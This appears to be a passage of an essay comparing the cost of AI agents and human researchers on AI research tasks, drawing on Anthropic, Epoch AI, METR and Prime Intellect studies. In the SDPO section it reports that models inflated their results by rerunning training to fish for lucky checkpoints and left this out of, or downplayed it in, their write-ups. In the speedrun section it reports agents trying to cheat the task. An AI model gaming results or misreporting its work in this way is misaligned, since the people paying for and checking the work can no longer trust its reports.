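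Human ideas were also poor value as starting points for agents. Agents did about as well in 30 runs without a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs that each began with one, and a proposal cost up to $1,200. In the weak-to-strong study, however, vague suggestions had helped a great deal. One possible reason the proposals did not help is that the agents in the August study had already read a survey of the literature. In a further test on a single problem, five different proposals made the search more varied at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

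The August methods transferred better than the weak-to-strong one, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used to develop them. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. They closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's released version closed 72%. The agents were optimising for the same kind of test that measured the result, which probably inflated their figure, and Anthropic hasn't published what either effort cost.

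### Two unpublished papers

Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a numerical score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions without one. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent received each paper's central question, and a member of the original team graded its answer as a conference reviewer would. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the grader has spent months on the same problem.

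One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model for tables of numbers was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for inference, a separate budget for processors and open access to the web. Each could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty processor setups and ran hundreds of experiments with little help. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled those of the original teams.

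The agents then gave up on good ideas too soon. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and several methods but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

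One agent used just over a third of its inference budget and the other about 40%, or between $1,000 and $1,250 each. Both finished with hours to spare, even after a one-day extension. A larger budget would have made no difference without a change to how the agents decided when to stop. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures.

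The study shows that these agents could not produce a good paper for $3,000 of inference plus processors, but it doesn't show that a person could on the same budget. At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of work, and few researchers could start from scratch on an unfamiliar question and produce an acceptable NeurIPS paper in that time. The two human papers took months and had seven and four authors.

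An equal-cost comparison would require each author's pay, processor use and hours worked, including time spent on writing and abandoned ideas. Reviewers would also need to grade the human papers on the same scale, preferably without knowing who wrote which. Ideally, dated drafts would be available so that reviewers could grade what the authors had after 20 or 200 hours of work.

Suppose researchers originally spent 1,000 hours, or $150,000, on one paper. The same money would buy 50 agent runs at the full $3,000 each. If each run independently had even a 2% chance of producing an acceptable paper, the chance of getting at least one would be 64%. The five runs in the study, two of them pilots, are far too few to rule out a 2% rate. However, someone would have to find the acceptable paper, and Kirgis and colleagues report that an expert needs days to grade one properly. Two days of grading would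 cost $2,400, nearly as much as the run itself, so the $150,000 would pay for only 27 graded runs and the chance would fall to 42%.

Cheaper AI reviewers might do some of this work. They rightly rejected most of the drafts, but both final papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. *Time to REFLECT* found that model judges struggle to pick the one sound research run from a group, which suggests that an employer shouldn't rely on AI reviewers to recognise good work.

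The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Neither is likely to have changed the outcome, because they rejected the papers by a wide margin. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or couldn't move past their early conclusions.

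### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a particular human discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 processor hours, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a technique that would improve on a strong baseline.

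Neither Sol nor Fable came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable's method brought no improvement.

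Both models also reported inflated results, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs, some of which looked better by chance. Fable described some of these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left its repeated runs out of its write-up. Owen and Bye consider it unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour. Someone who paid for this work would also have to pay an expert to discover that most of it was worthless, and the agents' cost should include that expert's time.

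Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique, but still didn't match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. These runs can't be compared with the inventors' work at equal cost, since the models got the main idea without spending anything to find it. They do suggest that the agents had other problems besides a shortage of ideas.

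To compare the agents with SDPO's inventors at equal cost, Epoch AI would need to know how long the inventors worked, what they were paid and how many processor hours they used, including for experiments left out of the paper. If the inventors used 30,000 processor hours, the agents had a tenth as many, but if they used 1,000, the agents had three times as many and the agents' failure looks much worse.

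The human curve matters too, because 15% of the gain may correspond to far more or far less than 15% of the cost. If the inventors got that far in their first week and spent months on the rest, the agents' result would be equivalent to one week of human work, and a few thousand dollars would be a reasonable price for it.

Choosing a successful paper also leaves out the cost of human failure. Epoch AI picked SDPO because it worked, and no benchmark includes the teams that spent as much on ideas that failed. If one such project in five succeeds, the expected human cost of a success is five times what the successful team spent. Cost-of-pass makes the same correction for agents. The correction also applies to the two NeurIPS papers, which the researchers selected for their quality.

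### Why agents won two contests and lost two

One explanation for the pattern is that agents do well when they have a score to improve. In the two Anthropic studies, an agent could find out within hours whether an idea worked, so it could have many bad ideas and still succeed. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the ability to sense which ideas are worth pursuing. The NeurIPS questions had no score, so the agents had to decide what would count as an answer and when a negative result was strong enough to abandon an idea. They did both badly, and they left money unspent that could have paid for trying many more ideas.

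But a score isn't enough, since Epoch AI's agents had one and still failed. *ResearchGym (2026)* tested an agent based on GPT-5, a weaker model than those in the four studies, on five problems from published papers after removing the papers' own methods. The agent also had scoring scripts and could run for up to 24 hours, yet it improved on the existing baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. That run also beat the human solution. One success in 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%, so a success on such problems could take a few runs or several hundred.

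The cost of each attempt probably matters as much as the score. A method in the August study needed half an hour of training on one processor, so Epoch AI's 3,000 processor hours would have been enough to train 6,000 such methods. Techniques such as SDPO need larger experiments, and the agent learns less per dollar from each one. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with alignment problems that only show up when a model works for days at a time.

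The amount of human effort offers a different explanation, because it varied along with the kind of task.

| Study | Human work the agents had to beat | Score during the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | A week of tuning by two people, about $16,800 | Yes, unlimited | Agents far ahead |
| Ten alignment failures | Proposals of up to eight hours, $1,200 each | Yes, for agents only | Agents ahead on all seven problems compared |
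| Unpublished questions | Months of work by seven and four authors | No | Both agents' papers rejected |
| SDPO | A successful research project, cost unknown | Yes | At most 15% of the human gain at similar training time |

The agents beat work that took one person at most two weeks, but lost to finished research projects. The apple-picking model would predict this even if every task had a perfect metric to optimize. It would also predict that two researchers given several months for weak-to-strong training might overtake the agents, and that a researcher given only 20 hours for a NeurIPS question might do no better than the agents did.

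Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. One would give people months on a problem with a cheap and reliable score, and record their progress. The other would give people and agents the same few thousand dollars for an open-ended question, and have reviewers grade the results blind. If the agents kept their lead in the first experiment but lost the second, judgment would be what they lack. If people overtook the agents in the first and both sides failed in the second, the size of the budget would be the better explanation.

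## Spending curves on a problem experts have already worked on

None of those four studies shows what people would have achieved with half or twice the money. METR tried to estimate the spending curves for both agents and people in its July 2026 note on the expenditure horizon. It ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that volunteers had been working on for two years, and estimated how much labour the volunteers had put into each further gain.

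### The contest

Each contestant trains a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. All contestants use eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the shortest training time wins. They may change almost anything else, including the model's design and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

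METR chose this problem because it has a clear score, each result takes minutes to check, and the public record gives some idea of the human effort. Progress also comes in small, fairly regular steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind one drop in the record time, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds. The work resembles part of what AI laboratories do, and large models such as Kimi K2 have been trained with Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the third record. Still, the speedrun model is tiny by commercial standards, and a trick that saves a second on it may not help a large one.

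A recent starting record may already contain agents' work, while an old one lets a model use later improvements it remembers from its training data. METR first tried record 12, from November 2024, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" from later records. METR set those runs aside and started again from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. None of the models showed knowledge of later records.

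### What 1% costs a person

METR interviewed two contributors who together hold 25 of the 82 records and asked how long six of those records took. The last column below shows the hours divided by the gain.

| Record | Reduction in training time | Hours reported | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
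| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The cost of a 1% gain varied more than tenfold, so only an average over many records is much use. Record 43 was a one-line change taken from an existing paper, and it worked after about two attempts. Record 38 also came from a paper, but its contributor spent days on tuning that mostly failed.

For the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours, after warning it that finished code doesn't show failed attempts. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. They were too low for the six records in the table, so METR multiplied all of them by 1.58, the ratio of reported to estimated hours. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, and METR rounds the cost to $2,500.

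The correction factor is based on only six records, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. The cost of a 1% gain could therefore be from about $1,600 to $3,900, even if every contributor remembered their hours perfectly. The model's estimates also did not correlate with the size of the gain. METR takes this as a sign that the model wasn't simply guessing more hours for bigger gains, but estimates that contained little information about effort would also show no correlation.

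With the correction, all the work on the contest up to April 2026 comes to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. Early gains were far cheaper, at around $200 per 1%. In METR's April study of the first 77 records, only one of the first 20, Muon, was an original invention. The others applied or adapted known techniques that other people had already paid to develop, which helps explain the low early cost. About a third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times.

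METR therefore based its human curve on the records from 19 onwards. These represent about $200,000 of labour and cut the training time by 57%, and no single one of them cut it by more than 8%. Over this period, the cost of a 1% gain hardly changed. Economists often assume that research gets harder as a field advances, for example with the equation

(dA/dt)/A = R · A^(−β)

where A is the speed of the program, R is research effort, and β is how quickly further gains become harder. If each 1% costs the same after the speed has doubled, β is about zero. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The two contributors offered a possible reason, which is that their tools and intuition improved while the remaining ideas became harder to find.

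The estimate leaves out the contributors' processors, their background thinking and the hours spent by people who tried but never set a record. Including any of these would raise the human figure. Counting 28 hours of background thinking for each of the six records, for example, would bring their total to 310 hours and the cost of a 1% gain to about $4,700.

### What $10,000 bought from an agent

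METR tested six models with one run each, allowing up to $10,000 for tokens and processors over five days. Each agent controlled 32 H100 processors, enough for four copies of the contest's machine, and could continue working while its experiments ran. In earlier trials with a single machine, agents spent money about half as fast and seemed slightly less ambitious. The harness also included prompts to keep going, because agents often declared the job finished before they had tried very hard.

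Agents had tried to cheat in early versions of the task, so METR restricted what they could change. They could edit only one file, while a protected program controlled the clock, checked that the model was untrained at the start, and calculated the loss. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked. METR told them to explore each idea with a few training runs and to confirm promising ideas with eight runs.

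After each run, METR retested every program reported as progress, along with the three best programs from every $500 of spending. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, each gain roughly equal to one or two human records.

Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from giving a larger share of the training steps to the last stage, which uses longer passages. The model being trained then reached the target about 60 steps sooner. GPT-5.5 examined its timing logs and rewrote the code that feeds text to the processors, a change the contest's maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch. But GPT-5.5 also produced about 650 variants of its program, mostly by adjusting the same few settings.

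The maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge into the contest's code, although many were "fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for other models. The rejected ideas included stopping as soon as the loss first touched the target, and freezing part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. These save time in this contest but are too closely fitted to its target loss to be reliable. The acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup (0.9% of the training time) and 50% of GPT-5.5's (0.5%).

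At $2,500 per 1%, human labour would have cost $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's full gain and $2,250 to match the acceptable part. An employer who let the agent spend all $10,000 would have paid several times the cost of human labour, so the agent could be good value only if someone stopped it early.

### How much the horizon depends on the human estimate

METR puts the expenditure horizon at $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the two models that made no real progress. The lowest of the four positive horizons is $600. These figures include ideas that the maintainer would reject. Without those ideas, the horizon could be no more than about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

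METR also recalculated the horizons for cheaper and more expensive human work. Dividing each horizon by the cost of a 1% gain gives the gain that the agent and the person both achieve for the same money.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5's horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
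| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. At the two higher costs, the agent has found nearly everything it will find by the time the person catches up, so the horizon is roughly the agent's total gain multiplied by the human cost of 1%. At $1,000, the person progresses so fast that the agent falls behind permanently after spending $120. The low end of the correction factor's interval, $1,600, is between these two cases, and a modest error in the human estimate there could change the horizon by thousands of dollars.

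METR argues that its method is fairly robust, because changing the human cost should affect the horizon more than it affects the gain at the crossing. That is true between $2,500 and $10,000, where the gain barely moves. Between $1,000 and $2,500, the gain rises elevenfold for Opus 4.8, and the ranking of the two models reverses.

The most expensive case is realistic for some employers. At Anthropic's average pay, the same Opus 4.8 run would have a horizon of more than $14,000 if the company's researchers needed as many hours as the volunteers did.

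Experiments took up most of the agents' spending, since keeping 32 processors busy for five days costs $7,680 at $2 an hour each. A cheaper harness would mainly increase the saving rather than the horizon. Even a free agent that found the same improvements would have a horizon of only $3,750, which is what human researchers spend to reach a 1.5% gain. If Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.3% gain for $1,000 instead of $3,300, a buyer would have saved $2,300 on work that currently costs the same whether agents or humans do it.

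### One run each, on a tree already picked

METR ran each model only once, so it can't tell whether one model is better than another or just had a luckier run. Its error bands cover the noise in timing each program, but not the chance that a second run would have found different ideas. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, gives some idea of that variation from a larger experiment on another version of the contest. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 8% of the distance between the starting program and the human record. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is small enough that it could easily be due to luck.

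Earlier agents' work on the program may also have shortened the horizons. *Aster* (2026), a paper on one of the four AI systems credited with records before number 78, reports gains of 1.3%, 0.9% and 1.6% for the first three. Together these gains are more than twice what Opus 4.8 added, and they would have cost about $9,500 in human labour at METR's rate. The records don't include what the AI systems spent, how many attempts failed or how much people guided them.

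It is also unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI trained their models on the speedrun, though Prime Intellect says OpenAI uses it to test models. METR expects an agent trained on the speedrun to do very well at first, which would overstate its ability on new problems, but also warns that the horizon would be unrepresentatively short. Both could be true if the agent quickly applied what it had learned and then had little left to find. METR suggests measuring horizons on several hard problems to guard against this.

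### Newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the six models didn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were already available. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, tested all three on the speedrun's optimiser track. On this track, contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss.

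In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on eight H200 processors without internet access. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
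| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 did better in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week. Its returns diminished, but its curve did not flatten as early as those in METR's test. Its processors would have cost about $3,300 at $2 an hour each, not including tokens.

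Fable 5 would therefore probably have a longer expenditure horizon than the models METR tested, but the horizon can't be calculated from these results because they don't include an estimate of the labour behind the human entry. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued the best one after a day, so the cost of the winning run doesn't include the cost of the others.

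Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had similar ideas, but the best models ran better experiments. These models repeated borderline results before deciding and retested rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. One such late retest saved Fable 5 another 31 steps. No model invented a fundamentally new method. The speedrun's main track may also be harder for agents. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight processors and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

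Agents with access to other people's work had already beaten a human record in May. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990 at the time. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had used about 14,000 processor hours, worth $28,000 at $2 an hour. The company ran them on chips that would otherwise have been idle, so its real cost may have been much lower. People stepped in about 100 times, and both agents built heavily on methods that human contestants had just published. When Prime Intellect required the agents to come up with new ideas, neither improved on its starting point. By August, the human record was down to 2,600.

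### When progress isn't steady

METR's straight line for human progress soon stopped fitting well. By October 2026, the record on the main track had fallen to 39.9 seconds, less than half the March record. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then described cutting it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on short sequences of tokens. This sixfold speedup was larger than all the earlier gains since the start of 2025 combined.

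A sixfold speedup equals about 178 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, they would have taken more than 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. If Brunborg's idea actually took 500 hours, or $75,000, averaging that with the $200,000 of labour behind records 19 to 82 gives a cost of a little over $1,000 per 1% gain. That is close to METR's cheapest case, in which Opus 4.8's horizon is only $120.

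Someone who hires a researcher for a month can't count on an idea like that, so $2,500 may still be a fair price for an ordinary gain. But an average taken over a period without breakthroughs leaves out the small chance of a very large gain, which may be much of what laboratories pay researchers for. METR had warned that the method works best where progress is smooth. If breakthroughs are rare, testers would need many long runs by both humans and agents to compare how often each produces one.

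### Autoresearch

Karpathy's experiment of March 2026 is the best-known demonstration of an agent improving a training program, but it has no spending curve for human researchers. In his system, autoresearch, an agent edits the program, trains a model for up to five minutes and keeps the change if the loss falls. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent kept 20 of 700 changes and that these also worked on a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), they cut the time the larger model needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

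The 11% is much larger than the 1.5% Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's test, but one person had tuned Karpathy's program, whereas dozens of contestants had worked on the speedrun. If improving Karpathy's program cost as little as METR's rate for early speedrun records, about $200 per 1%, a person could have matched the agent for $2,200. At METR's later rate of $2,500 per 1%, it would have cost $27,500. Whether an agent that cost $5,000 would be cheaper than a person therefore depends on which rate applies.

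The program seems to have still had easy gains left. A second round of autoresearch cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65 after Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun, as he explained on Hacker News. Two of the changes that helped, the smear gate and the backout connection, were already in the speedrun's code. Later, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that another automated system could reach the previous best loss on an autoresearch benchmark 1.3 times faster.

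## Benchmark records on whether agents are getting dearer relative to people

The speedrun test covered six models on one problem, which is too little data to show a trend. METR's time-horizon data go back to models from 2019, but two analyses of them reached opposite conclusions about whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people they could replace.

Both accept that the cost of a typical task is rising. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks uses more tokens per task than one that manages only ten-minute tasks, but a person also costs more for eight hours than for ten minutes. The ratio of agent cost to human cost therefore rises only if spending per task grows faster than task length. If both triple every year, the ratio stays the same. If task length triples every year while spending grows tenfold, an agent that costs 3% as much as a person today would cost as much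 as the person in about three years.

### Hourly costs from a spending chart

In December 2025, Ord asked whether AI agents were getting more expensive relative to people and found that almost nobody was tracking this. By his figures, models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold in seven years, and the number of tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset much of the added cost, but perhaps not all. If they hadn't, the leading models might be like Formula 1 cars, showing what engineers can build regardless of cost.

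He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon in hours of human work. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

Since METR's total spending per model was no guide to the minimum needed, Ord worked from a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the horizon T that each model reaches against the budget B for each task, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The hourly cost is c = B/T, so

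log T = log B − log c

All points with the same hourly cost therefore lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower hourly costs give lines further to the left. The human curve roughly follows the $120-an-hour line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten. An agent's hourly cost is lowest where its curve just touches a line of constant hourly cost, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Hourly cost falls up to this point, because spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and rises afterwards. Ord also marks a saturation point, where the slope has dropped to a tenth, so lengthening the horizon by 1% takes 10% more spending. He acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is arbitrary, though it roughly matches where the curves look flat.

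At their cheapest points, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), all well below the human rate of $120. The rates are much higher at longer horizons. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its final plateau begins, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the human rate.

GPT-5 reaches a horizon of 45 minutes on a budget of about $10, or $13 an hour, and a horizon of two hours on about $240, or $120 an hour. Extending the horizon by that hour and a quarter therefore costs another $230, or $184 for each extra hour. By this measure, GPT-5's average hourly cost at two hours matches the human rate, but the cost of each extra hour is already above it.

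Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the cheapest point and at saturation. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in spending, and that practical use of agents will fall further behind the published horizons.

He had doubts about the data. The prices of OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates, and the true costs could be several times lower. If o3's true price were a third of the estimate, its $350 an hour would fall to about $117, just below the human rate. Some curves also turn upwards at the end because those models gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, so the models may have been making progress even where the curves are flat.

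The chart included only some of METR's models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, which a claim about change over time needs. He told a reader in a reply that the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it. METR's later chart in tokens still showed that models with longer horizons used more tokens, but it can't show how their cost compares with a wage.

### Cost ratios from individual runs

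*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the opposite view. In 2026 the blog also published a more detailed reanalysis of METR's data, and Ord commented on a draft. The reanalysis estimates the cost of each run from its token count and divides it by the cost of having a person do the same task.

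The first test covers tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as each model's horizon. Among successful runs, the median cost ratio for current models was about 3%, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate of $120. The ratio showed no upward trend, even though horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

The second test was whether a few expensive successes on long tasks had extended the horizons. Among successful runs, the ratio was lower on longer tasks, which suggests that the successes that extended the horizons were affordable. It doesn't show that agents work more efficiently on long tasks, since they may succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

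The third test limits what an agent may spend. For a given cap, such as a quarter of the human cost, the affordable horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) · P(cost within the cap, given success) ≥ 1/2

The reanalysis fits a separate curve to each probability, because the first falls as tasks get longer and the second rises. Without a cap, horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. With caps from a quarter down to 1/32 of the human cost, the doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months. For a two-hour task at $150 an hour, the tightest cap is about $9. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% gave doubling times of 2.8 to 3.1 months, although fewer models met the strictest caps.

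A horizon that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. Under a fixed percentage cap, the dollar limit at the horizon grows just as fast, from $9 to about $150. A chart of dollars per task would therefore show spending rising exponentially even if agents stayed equally cheap relative to people.

### A four-hour budget and a 1.6-hour horizon

The two analyses differ mainly in what they divide by the length of the horizon. Ord uses the budget on METR's chart, which is a limit that applies to every task. A run that hasn't finished within that budget counts as a failure. The reanalysis instead uses the cost of successful runs near the horizon.

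The limit can be far higher than the typical cost because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. If an agent starts to pass some four-hour tasks, the curve shifts and its 50% point may move from, say, 1.4 hours to 1.6. The agent reaches that 1.6-hour horizon only if the limit is high enough to cover the four-hour tasks. Dividing the limit by 1.6 hours therefore treats the cost of a four-hour task as the cost of a 1.6-hour task.

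GPT-5 shows how large the difference can be. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours account for most of the further growth in its horizon, from about two hours to about three and a half. (The last figure comes from METR's updated data, which give GPT-5 a longer horizon than the estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes.)

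Across the models in the reanalysis, dividing the limit by the horizon gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon. A uniform error would not affect the trend, but this one varies sevenfold between models, so it could create a trend or hide one. That variation undermines Ord's comparison more than the high absolute costs do.

### What failed runs cost

A buyer has to pay for failures too, and the median cost of a success leaves them out. Let a successful run cost c_s and a failed run c_f, and let p be the chance of success. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures for each success, so the cost of one success is

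c_s + c_f · (1 − p)/p

At the 50% horizon this is c_s + c_f. In an invented example, an agent has a two-hour horizon and a spending limit of $100 per task, and its successful runs on two-hour tasks cost $5. A person would charge $240 for the same task.

| Method | Dollars per hour of human work | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit divided by horizon | $50.00 | 42% |
| Successful runs only | $2.50 | 2% |
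| All runs, if failures stop at $10 | $7.50 | 6% |
| All runs, if failures use the full $100 | $52.50 | 44% |

Ord's method is nearly right if agents use up their whole budget whenever they fail, while the reanalysis is more accurate if they give up early. Determining which of these real agents do requires data on failed runs, which the reanalysis excludes from its main results.

One of the additional checks includes failed runs. This raises the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, reasoning models whose failed runs are also expensive, but leaves it about the same for most other models. There is still no upward trend. Ord's method may therefore be less misleading for o3 than the comparison with successful runs suggests, although the price estimate is still doubtful.

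A median can also hide the most expensive runs. If six out of ten runs cost $2 and four cost $100, the median is $2 but the average, which determines the total bill, is $41.20.

The capped horizons are better evidence on this point, because the cap also limits the cost of failed attempts. If no attempt may cost more than 1/32 of the human price and half the attempts succeed, then spending per success is at most 1/16 of the human price, or about 6%. To enforce the cap, a buyer would only need to know roughly what it would cost to have a person do each task.

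However, a buyer may not be able to get all the work done at an agent's low price per success. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, where retrying won't help, and has mixed results on the rest. An employer who tries an agent once, at 3% of the human cost, and hires a person for the half of tasks that fail would pay 53% of the human cost overall, if testing is free and reliable.

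### Prices, sample sizes and kinds of task

The costs in the reanalysis are approximate. METR's public data give one token total for most runs, without separating input from output. The reanalysis multiplies this total by the simple average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Suppose a model charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and 95% of the tokens in a run are input. The simple average is $9 per million, but the run costs $3.60 per million, or less with caching.

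If the totals include everything the model reads, this method probably overstates costs most for newer agents, which reread longer transcripts. Correcting the error would then lower the recent cost ratios and strengthen the case against Ord. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because OpenRouter charged twice Anthropic's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This makes an older model look too expensive and could hide a small increase since then. A check against a few runs with recorded costs suggested that the approximation was reasonable. Even if the 3% figure were off by a factor of two or three, it would still be far below 100%.

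There are also few tasks near each horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set took between one and four hours. If these were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, a band from 0.79 to 1.29 times a model's horizon would contain about five. METR has since enlarged the set, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports 228 tasks of all lengths. Widening or narrowing the band did not change the trend. But according to METR's January 2026 note on the horizons' limitations, the horizons are uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for the strongest models.

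Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. For tasks that require an agent to look at a screen and click, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that can do two hours of programming might manage only one to three minutes of visual computer work. A cost ratio of 3% for programming is therefore a poor guide to what such an agent would cost an office manager.

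The cost ratio also depends on which people the agents are compared with. The people METR hired to time its tasks had no prior knowledge of them, and in an earlier METR test, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the same gap applied here and wages were equal, an agent that cost 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer. Agents also do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests, so some of the successes in the data might not satisfy an employer. Both corrections raise the level of the cost ratio, but they affect its trend only if they have grown over time.

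### Falling prices and rising bills

A fixed level of ability can get cheaper while the best available model gets more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both changes on three benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · log(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ · t

where s is the model's score and t is time. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price changes for a given score. The table covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

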